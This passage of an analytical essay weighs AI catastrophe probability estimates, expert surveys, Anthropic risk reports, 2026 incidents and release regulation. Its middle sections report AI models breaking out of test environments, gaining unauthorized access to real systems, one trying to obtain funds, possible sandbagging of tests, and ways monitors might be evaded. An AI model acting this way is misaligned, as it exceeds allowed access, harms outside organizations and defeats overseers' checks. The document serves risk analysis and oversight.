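Each f is the chance that a protection fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If each of the four is as likely to fail as to work, the product is 6.25 percent. For the product to be below 1 percent with all four equally reliable, each must have more than a 68 percent chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who rules out a significant risk is unreasonably confident in these protections.

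That conclusion depends on their definitions. They look ahead a few thousand years, so a barrier or a ban has to hold much longer than it would for a forecast about 2036. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not an AI government that leaves people free in their private lives, which Christiano's takeover figure includes. The formula doesn't supply the four probabilities, so a reader can use it to see where two people disagree but not who is right.

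### What experts think mitigation would achieve

The largest recent attempt to measure how safety work affects the risk comes from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own.

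The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to late 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

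| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, and the risk includes harm from misuse, misalignment or accident. The experts thought reasonable effort would cut this risk by a little under half, to a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. Each percentage assumes either that the effort will be made or that it won't, so neither is an all-in estimate. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk at about 17 percent.

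Catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy. That is a much smaller event than in any of the leaders' figures, and Hurricane Katrina would meet the financial threshold. If every catastrophe caused just over $100 billion in damage, cutting the chance by 9.5 percentage points would save an expected $9.5 billion. If each killed just over a million people, the same cut would save about 95,000 lives in expectation. Either would justify a good deal of effort, but the stakes are very different from the survival of humanity.

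The 9.5 points are also less reliable than they look. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They didn't ask which measures would work. The same experts rated both scenarios, so they almost certainly noticed that the second was supposed to be safer. The study therefore shows that experts believe mitigation would help considerably, but it doesn't show how much of that help, if any, would come from a particular measure such as testing before release.

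News reports simplified the findings. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", but didn't mention that the estimate assumed no new mitigation or that purely financial harm could count. Another Axios article gave the figures with and without mitigation but left out the intangible harms.

The University of Queensland's press release (2026) combined the risks and reported at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI. In the study, 18 of the 24 risks each reached 10 percent under business as usual. The chance that at least one occurs can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, which is 21.5 percent. If the 18 risks were independent and exactly 10 percent each, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. The true figure depends on how much the risks overlap, which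 Saeri and colleagues warn they didn't assess.

### How the wording and the panel change the answer

The research group AI Impacts ran the most widely quoted survey of AI researchers in the fall of 2023. It surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and asked different respondents different versions of the extinction question.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
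|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the third probability should be no higher than the first, but its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and chance may explain part of the gap. But naming a cause probably also makes an outcome easier to imagine, and therefore more believable. Adding a 100-year limit should lower the estimate, but the median didn't change.

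The choice between median and mean matters even more. For the same question, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14 percent, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

Open questions also produce different results. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) discusses a University College London survey that let researchers describe their fears in their own words, and argues that asking how likely a ready-made scenario is steers people toward extremes. That is plausible, but an open question measures what comes to mind first, which isn't the same as what people consider likely or severe. The experts in the MIT and Queensland study ranked overreliance on AI eighth when they picked their top concerns and twentieth when they rated severity.

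Estimates depend more on who answers than on any of this. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group repeated its survey in 2024 and describes those results as "coming soon". A newer panel gave a much higher estimate. It consisted of 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential security in February 2026 and let the organizers publish their answers.

| Panel | Outcome | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
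| Expert forecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, same tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

The highest median is more than sixty times the lowest. Some of that gap is due to the broader outcome, and some is perhaps due to three years of progress in AI. The groups also differed. The summit invited leaders and thinkers who work on preventing such disasters, and people rarely choose that career if they consider the risk negligible. The tournament forecasters had good records on ordinary political and economic questions. Neither group is a neutral sample of informed opinion, and it isn't obvious what a neutral sample would be.

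The MIT and Queensland panel has the same problem. Some experts nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues note that experts on a danger tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practiced forecasters do. They also report that forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 percent. But the tournaments counted an event as a catastrophe only if it caused at least about 800 million deaths, so their figures don't refute the panel's 12 or 21.5 percent.

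### No reference class, theory or track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) take roughly the view that all of these estimates could be clear about what they mean and still be worthless. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a skeptic, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

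A forecaster can reason from similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers do this with records of earlier drivers. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these provides evidence about whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

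A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extrapolate to an impact large enough to destroy a civilization, though they have never seen one. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves judgment, which people can reasonably trust if the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge this with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent, and so overstates the probability of every event less likely than that, sometimes enormously. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and the difference barely affects their scores under the usual rules. If ε is the lowest figure the second forecaster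 will give, the average gap between their scores is about ε² under the logarithmic rule, and chance can obscure a gap that small until each has made roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts. With ε at 1 percent, that is 100 million forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it is a trillion.

The calculation applies to forecasters who differ over very small probabilities. It explains why we could not use a track record to decide whether to believe 1 percent or one in a million. But a track record would quickly expose a forecaster who said 20 percent about things that almost never happen. If 20 percent were right for each of 20 independent events, the chance that none of them would happen would be about 1 percent. So for figures as high as Amodei's or Hinton's, the obstacle is the missing reference class, because there are no 20 similar potential catastrophes to score them on.

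Waiting to see whether the predicted event happens would also do little to show how reliable an estimate is, even one as precise as Christiano's. Suppose a reader considers his 15 percent over three years and a skeptic's 0.3 percent equally likely to be right. If three years pass without a loss of control, the reader's confidence in Christiano's figure should fall only from 50 to 46 percent. If control is lost, the evidence will favor his figure, but it will come too late to be useful.

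Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment. Scoring rules can also push estimates up, since the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, and no comparable penalty for exaggerating a rare danger. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a respectable principle for a government, but it isn't evidence that the true probability is low.

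Averaging many opinions doesn't solve this. Averaging 2,778 independent responses shrinks random individual errors to about a fiftieth of their size, but it doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares. Shendruk wrote in September 2026 that a survey turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". She also pointed to the acknowledgement in the 2023 survey's own paper that experts in a subject often forecast poorly.

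Other critics repeated the objection after Hubinger's post. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that a probability from the head of alignment science implies expertise and evidence that don't exist. He wrote that epidemiologists in the pandemic could study earlier outbreaks, but that AI extinction has no comparable precedent. He accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants people to warn about them without numbers.

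That advice has a drawback, because words hide disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor take the episode as proof that officials turn numbers back into vague feelings. But if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have learned how much risk she thought was consistent with optimism.

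### Deciding without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't impose burdens on people because of probabilities that nobody can justify to them. Some defenders of these estimates think this objection misunderstands what a probability is. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) called it "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology", the theory in which probabilities express degrees of belief. That reply doesn't address their argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

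In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting company Metaculus, argues that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful in general and can inform policy. According to a summary of the paper, these probabilities also make people accountable for their predictions about AI progress and complement other tools, such as scenario planning.

The best argument on this side is that a government can't avoid having an estimate. Suppose that a precaution costs K and removes a share e of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost L. It is worth its price if

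p > K / (e × L)

where p is the chance of the catastrophe without the precaution. With invented numbers, a precaution that costs $10 billion and halves the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe is worthwhile if p is above 2 percent. A government that weighs only these costs and declines the precaution is acting as if p were lower than that, whether or not any official has written a number down.

This shows that some judgment about p is unavoidable, but it doesn't make anyone's judgment reliable. If the four panels had all been estimating this catastrophe, the expert forecasters' median of 0.38 percent would be too low to justify the precaution, but the other three medians would be high enough. The decision would therefore depend on which panel the government believed. If the precaution cost $1 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.2 percent and all four medians would justify it.

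Unreliable estimates are therefore good enough for deciding on precautions that impose small burdens, but poor guides to those that impose large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reach much the same conclusion by starting from the policies. They want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. The formula also shows why they are wary of treating extinction as infinitely bad. As L grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, so any nonzero probability justifies any precaution and the estimate no longer affects the decision.

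Their argument is weaker when they add that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about which policies raise it. A sensible test would also cover whether a policy helps if the risk turns out to be high.

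Another reader pointed out that every estimate of what safety work achieves needs a baseline without that work, and no clear one exists. Climate scientists can describe a world without efforts to cut emissions, because a company gains little from cutting its own. AI companies, however, would do some safety work anyway, because they want their products to do what users ask. Christiano had the same doubt about his 50 percent. The MIT and Queensland study partly avoids this problem by using existing practices as its baseline, but those practices have changed since 2025, so its 21.5 percent can't simply be applied to current ones.

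The objection is also weaker in one respect than it was in 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind about the risk. By September 2026, Amodei and Christiano were both pointing to AI agents that had acted against their developers' wishes and to AI's growing role in AI research. No one can derive a figure of 15 percent from such evidence, but it is relevant to the steps that lead to the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that forecasts of well-defined AI milestones can be useful, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

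The strongest reason to prefer estimates that state their conditions is that people can check some of those conditions. According to Christiano's statement, OpenAI has predicted that AI might be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months. If that hasn't happened by early 2028, it would be a reason to lower Christiano's three-year figure. A bare "10 to 20 percent" can't be checked this way. The last step, from superintelligence to catastrophe, will remain a matter of judgment, as Christiano acknowledges. He offers his numbers to convey his beliefs and the rough size of the problem, and doesn't claim that they come from a model that gives "precise or stable estimates".

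Using the numbers in that way, a government can learn that serious people disagree by a factor of sixty, and that many of them consider the danger far too large to ignore. That is a good reason to fund research, monitoring and other measures that would be worthwhile even if the lowest estimates were right. A burdensome restriction, such as a demanding rule on releases, needs reasons that people who reject the estimates could also examine.

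## What companies say about the risk of a single model

AI companies publish most of their evidence about individual models in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their abilities, behavior in tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports on its most capable models, including ones it doesn't sell. Amodei linked to the latest of these in his September essay on slowing down. In that report, Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from misalignment in its own models as "low", while Amodei, its chief executive, gives a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

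### What Anthropic assessed in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers the company's models as of July 15. It deals with misaligned models, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. It does not treat cyberattacks as a separate danger, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found odd.

The section on misalignment covers models using their access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might hold back effort on safety research, poison the training data of future models, copy itself to computers outside the company's control, or undermine decisions in a major government. The rating applies mainly to Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, and to a somewhat more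 capable model that it uses internally, known only as Model 2.

Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behavior after safeguards have done their work. It divides misalignment into kinds, and the risk from each kind is a product of three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

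| Kind of misalignment | How dangerous Anthropic thinks it is | Whether safeguards would prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, and present in a broad range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

The ratings are words, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic has strictly defined where "very low" ends and "low" begins. The ratings also describe expected harm, which combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be, so "low" can't be converted into a probability to compare with Amodei's.

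Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get around oversight. In tests, they are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at disguising what they do, and at misbehaving selectively. If models can't hide severe misbehavior, the fact that nobody has seen any is good evidence that there is little of it. But as Mowshowitz points out, a model with such capabilities might recognize the tests and perform badly on purpose.

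Anthropic concedes that several of its other claims would fail if this one did. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a severe, hidden misalignment, a 10 percent chance that the misalignment would lead to catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50 percent chance that safeguards fail. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.05 percent. But if models are better at hiding than Anthropic thinks, the chance of such misalignment might be 10 percent and the chance that safeguards fail 90 percent. The risk would then be 0.9 percent, eighteen times as high, because one mistake affected two of the factors.

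Monitoring is another part of the evidence. AI monitors check a large share of the work that employees give the models, a second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining transcripts a week. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases Anthropic tested, it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. That may be tolerable if the losses are random, but if they follow a pattern, a model could learn to misbehave in ways that the filter discards.

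### What would change the rating

Anthropic has no numerical threshold for misalignment risk. In August it raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating, but it made the change as a precaution against errors in those arguments.

Anthropic has something closer to a trigger for automated research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to help. It treats this as an early warning. It worries most about recursive self-improvement fast enough to multiply the effective scale of AI development by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. Anthropic also tests whether models can diagnose problems its staff have already solved. Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3 percent of them and Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks 85 percent would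 indicate a full substitute for its research staff.

Anthropic also rated this risk "low", but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A test can't measure how much better the latest model is when every new model gets nearly full marks.

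In the same report, Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological weapons. A threshold is useful mostly because it is fixed in advance, though new evidence can be a good reason to change it. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to adjust their thresholds whenever a model crosses one in a way that looks harmless. He also expects them to be careful with an obviously dangerous model that is technically below a threshold. If he is right, the ratings depend more on the judgment of a few people at each company than the documents suggest.

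### The latest system card

Anthropic released its newest model in two forms on November 9. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. The same model weights can therefore carry different levels of risk, depending on who has access and what the safeguards block.

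Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's system card keeps misalignment risk at "low", and he tentatively agrees. The card also describes trials in which experts used the model on difficult biological tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz found the decision reasonable but wanted to know what score would have changed it.

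He objected to the card's treatment of automated research. A few days earlier, the testing group METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If Anthropic's threshold of a doubling refers to the same quantity, the central estimate is just below it and the upper end is well above it. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. With an estimate that uncertain, the decision depends on whether the company must show that it is below the threshold, which would be hard, or can continue until there is proof that it is above.

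### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its documents, OpenAI mainly rates what a model can do. Its April 2025 framework classes dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as "high" if they could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "critical" if they could open unprecedented ones. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is far less than the harm a p(doom) refers to.

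In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Lacking good evidence that Astra didn't have these capabilities was reason enough for the delay, whether or not OpenAI thought the model would probably cause a disaster. Astra was on the market by early September, so OpenAI had evidently resolved its doubts by then.

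Google DeepMind's safety framework similarly defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds to give testers some warning. A statement that a Gemini model has not reached such a level describes that model's abilities, not the probability of a catastrophe. It would still be true if Google's leaders thought the next decade was extremely dangerous.

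METR assessed AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in February and March 2026, and reviewed 44 documented cases of misalignment. According to URIBurner's summary of the results, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the main finding was that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments, in which copies of a model run without authorization. Such a deployment could still be small and easy to shut down, so the finding is compatible with a low rating for catastrophic risk, but it raises doubts about how well companies control their systems.

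### Why "low" is compatible with 25 percent

| | Anthropic's August rating for misalignment | Amodei's 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Catastrophic harm through misaligned behavior | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Systems | Models that existed by July 15, 2026 | All AI, from every developer |
| Horizon | Harm that those models set in motion | None stated, probably the whole transition to powerful AI |
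| Safeguards | The ones in place | Probably whatever people will have built by then |
| Form | A word for expected harm | A probability |

Almost all the difference could come from which systems are being assessed. Hubinger likewise calls the risk from present models low but fears their successors. In the pilot for these reports, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that misalignment risk from Anthropic's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Hubinger was one of the pilot's two internal reviewers.

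Mythos 5's rating can include harm caused by a later model. If Mythos 5 planted a flaw in its successor's training data and the successor later caused a disaster, the harm would count toward Mythos 5's rating, but not if the successor went wrong on its own.

Amodei's 25 percent and the misalignment rating also cover different outcomes. His January essay lists dictators seizing power and mass unemployment among its dangers, and a model can contribute to either while doing exactly what its owner wants. The misalignment rating leaves out such cases. Anthropic discusses how automated research could affect the balance of power between nations but gives no probability, writing that the probabilities are "difficult to assess" and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. The 25 percent is thus Amodei's own estimate, and Anthropic has not adopted it even in the document where such a number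 would be most useful.

Someone assessing the risk of a single model can examine the monitoring that Anthropic runs now and subtract the harm it should prevent, but forecasting an AI catastrophe requires guessing what monitoring every developer will have when much more capable systems arrive.

### What the two statements imply about later models

Amodei's forecast and a low rating fit together only if later systems are much more dangerous, or if a good deal of the danger comes from sources the rating leaves out. To see how much more dangerous, suppose that the AI industry goes through 20 generations of frontier models, counting the present one, and that the whole 25 percent comes from them. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the chances that each generation causes the catastrophe, given that the earlier ones did not, then

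25% = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h₂₀)

| Risk from the present generation | Total after 20 generations if the risk stays the same | Increase per generation needed to reach 25% | Risk from the twentieth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 23% | 5.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 43% | 8.4% |

Anthropic has not said that "low" means any of these percentages. A reader who takes it to mean 0.1 percent would have to believe that the twentieth generation is about 55 times as dangerous as the present one, and that the last four generations account for more than half of the total risk.

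If the danger arrives with superintelligence, the risk could instead stay near zero for years and then jump within a single generation. The last model's rating would then be a badly misleading guide to the next one's, whereas under a steady rise of 23 percent it is a good first guess. Anthropic acknowledges in its report's limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

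The company's misalignment ratings have risen by one step in a little over a year.

| Date | Models | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed as of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
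| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Low |

This is weak evidence of a trend, since the risk could have multiplied several times without changing the rating, or barely moved when the rating changed. The June entry shows how fine the distinction between ratings is. The summary of that system card first gave the risk as "low", and on June 25 Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match the body. Seven weeks later the company rated Mythos 5 again, together with Model 2, and this time it meant "low". Anthropic gave the incidents as its reason, so the change probably reflects what it had learned about its models more than any new danger in them.

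A better reason to expect the risk to rise is that as models improve, people give them harder work and more access, which can outweigh an improvement in their behavior. In the *System Card* for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model had no significant coherent goals of its own that conflicted with the company's, but probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous mountains.

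Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with that model in April, says the company would have to speed up its work on reducing risk just to keep risks low. The company also saw an achievable path to significant improvement. Three days after publication, it clarified that this optimism applied to failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview, not to all future alignment risks. The optimism is therefore compatible with a pessimistic forecast.

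### The incidents of July 2026

The companies write their own ratings, and events in July tested those ratings. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in the episode that ended with attacks on Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

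The two disclosures were often reported together, as in Fortune (2026), but the circumstances were different. Anthropic's models were doing hacking exercises built by an outside partner, and their instructions described a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the open internet, so they did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic had also switched off their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests. If a model attacks a real company because it mistakes the company for part of an exercise, the people who set up the exercise have made a worse mistake than the model, and the attack is not strong evidence that the model is disposed to do harm.

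The incidents cast more doubt on Anthropic's ability to notice problems. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, describes a fourth incident found in that set, which occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" in February, it didn't know that an early version had already entered someone else's systems. It has since scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts in the second stage of that scan, so the result depends partly on how well one Claude model can judge another.

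Anthropic's August argument is that a misaligned model would have to try something harmful many times, that many attempts would happen where monitors can see them, and that the company would catch at least one. If each attempt has an independent one-in-four chance of being caught, ten attempts give a 94 percent chance of catching at least one. But the chances aren't independent if all the attempts happen where nobody is watching. The four incidents bear on this argument because they all took place in one partner's test environments, and Anthropic discovered them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

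Anthropic revised its misalignment rating by one step in response. It also revised an older rating for a different reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. When Anthropic learned this, it raised February's rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The model's abilities had not changed, but Anthropic had counted on a safeguard that was partly switched off. The same kind of error can affect any rating that takes safeguards into account.

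### Outside checks

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with varying access. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the written argument can find gaps in it, but could not have discovered that a filter was off.

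METR had much more access for its second review of the August report, including to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review is the best independent support for any of the ratings. It also shows that a company and its reviewer can agree on a "low" rating even if they disagree about whether a model has crossed the warning threshold.

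In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check training as well as finished models and report incidents. Members of Congress also pressed for answers. Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents it first disclosed were the only ones, or how one of its models had tried to obtain funds.

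The Financial Times reported that Anthropic withheld a model from Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It was presumably the one described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. Withholding it is not evidence that the model was dangerous, but the institute had recently shown why its tests are useful. On August 4, it reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, which Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a configuration error can't explain what it did.

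The card for Mythos 5.2, which came out two months later, includes a section on testing by the institute. Skipping that testing in September may have been a single lapse or a matter of timing. Either way, the company decided how much outside scrutiny its model would get before release, and it also decides what counts as "low".

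## Rules that can hold up a release, and what triggers them

Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has required the largest AI companies to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

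SB 53 is a disclosure law, so no official decides whether a model may be released. A company could publish an alarming report on its model and release the model the same day if its own framework allowed that. Two other states, New York and Illinois, had such laws by August 2026, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). Revenue thresholds are meant to spare small companies, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether they do.

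### Why Amodei moved beyond disclosure

Anthropic supported SB 53, partly because Amodei thought anything much stricter was premature. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or misbehave in ways that threatened humanity. It did not know exactly what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the biggest dangers.

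He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, he writes, requirements that mattered very little could end up taking 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list at all. Laws are much harder to rewrite than company policies. For the same reason, he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He hoped disclosure would produce the evidence for a better-targeted law later.

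By June 2026 he thought the evidence existed. His main example was Mythos Preview. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary Anthropic published with his essay, reports that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and thought serious risks from AI acting on its own might come shortly after.

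Amodei proposed regulating frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A manufacturer must show the FAA that a new design meets the agency's safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the FAA can ground the aircraft later if it turns out to be dangerous. Amodei wants outsiders to test and audit frontier models, and the government to block or reverse the release of any that don't meet high standards.

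He chose aircraft, cars and drugs for the comparison because they can kill many people if their makers are careless, though none of them threatens civilization. He wrote that the most powerful AI systems might before long be more like nuclear materials, "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety", and might then need more aggressive rules. He didn't propose those rules because he thought it was too early to design them. So his case for testing before release depends on what models could already do or might soon do. His 25 percent does not appear in the essay.

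### Anthropic's framework

On June 10, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, the legislative proposal that accompanies the essay. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It deals with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

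Developers would test their models for these dangers and publish the results. They would publish a system card with each significantly more capable model and a risk report at least every six months. They would also regularly hire an independent evaluator to examine the models and safeguards. The evaluator would publish a review and say in it whether they disagree with the company's risk assessment.

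The framework includes an option for lawmakers to let a government agency block a release, though they might prefer to start with something lighter. The agency could act if a developer had not completed and published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the company, or had too little time or access. None of these grounds requires evidence that a model is dangerous. The agency could also act if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, even with their safeguards, posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm".

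The agency could then fine the developer or forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. Anthropic also suggests allowing the agency to act only on the violations above, not on its own view of the risk, and perhaps requiring it to persuade a court before imposing any remedy.

A developer under this framework could release its model without proving it safe, unless the agency identified a violation. An aircraft maker, by contrast, cannot sell a design for passenger service until the FAA is satisfied. Amodei's essay calls for outside testing of models and for the government to block those that fail, but the framework requires developers to hire evaluators "regularly" and does not require a completed review before each release. A dangerous model could therefore be on the market for months before an evaluator reported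 on it, unless the law set a stricter timetable.

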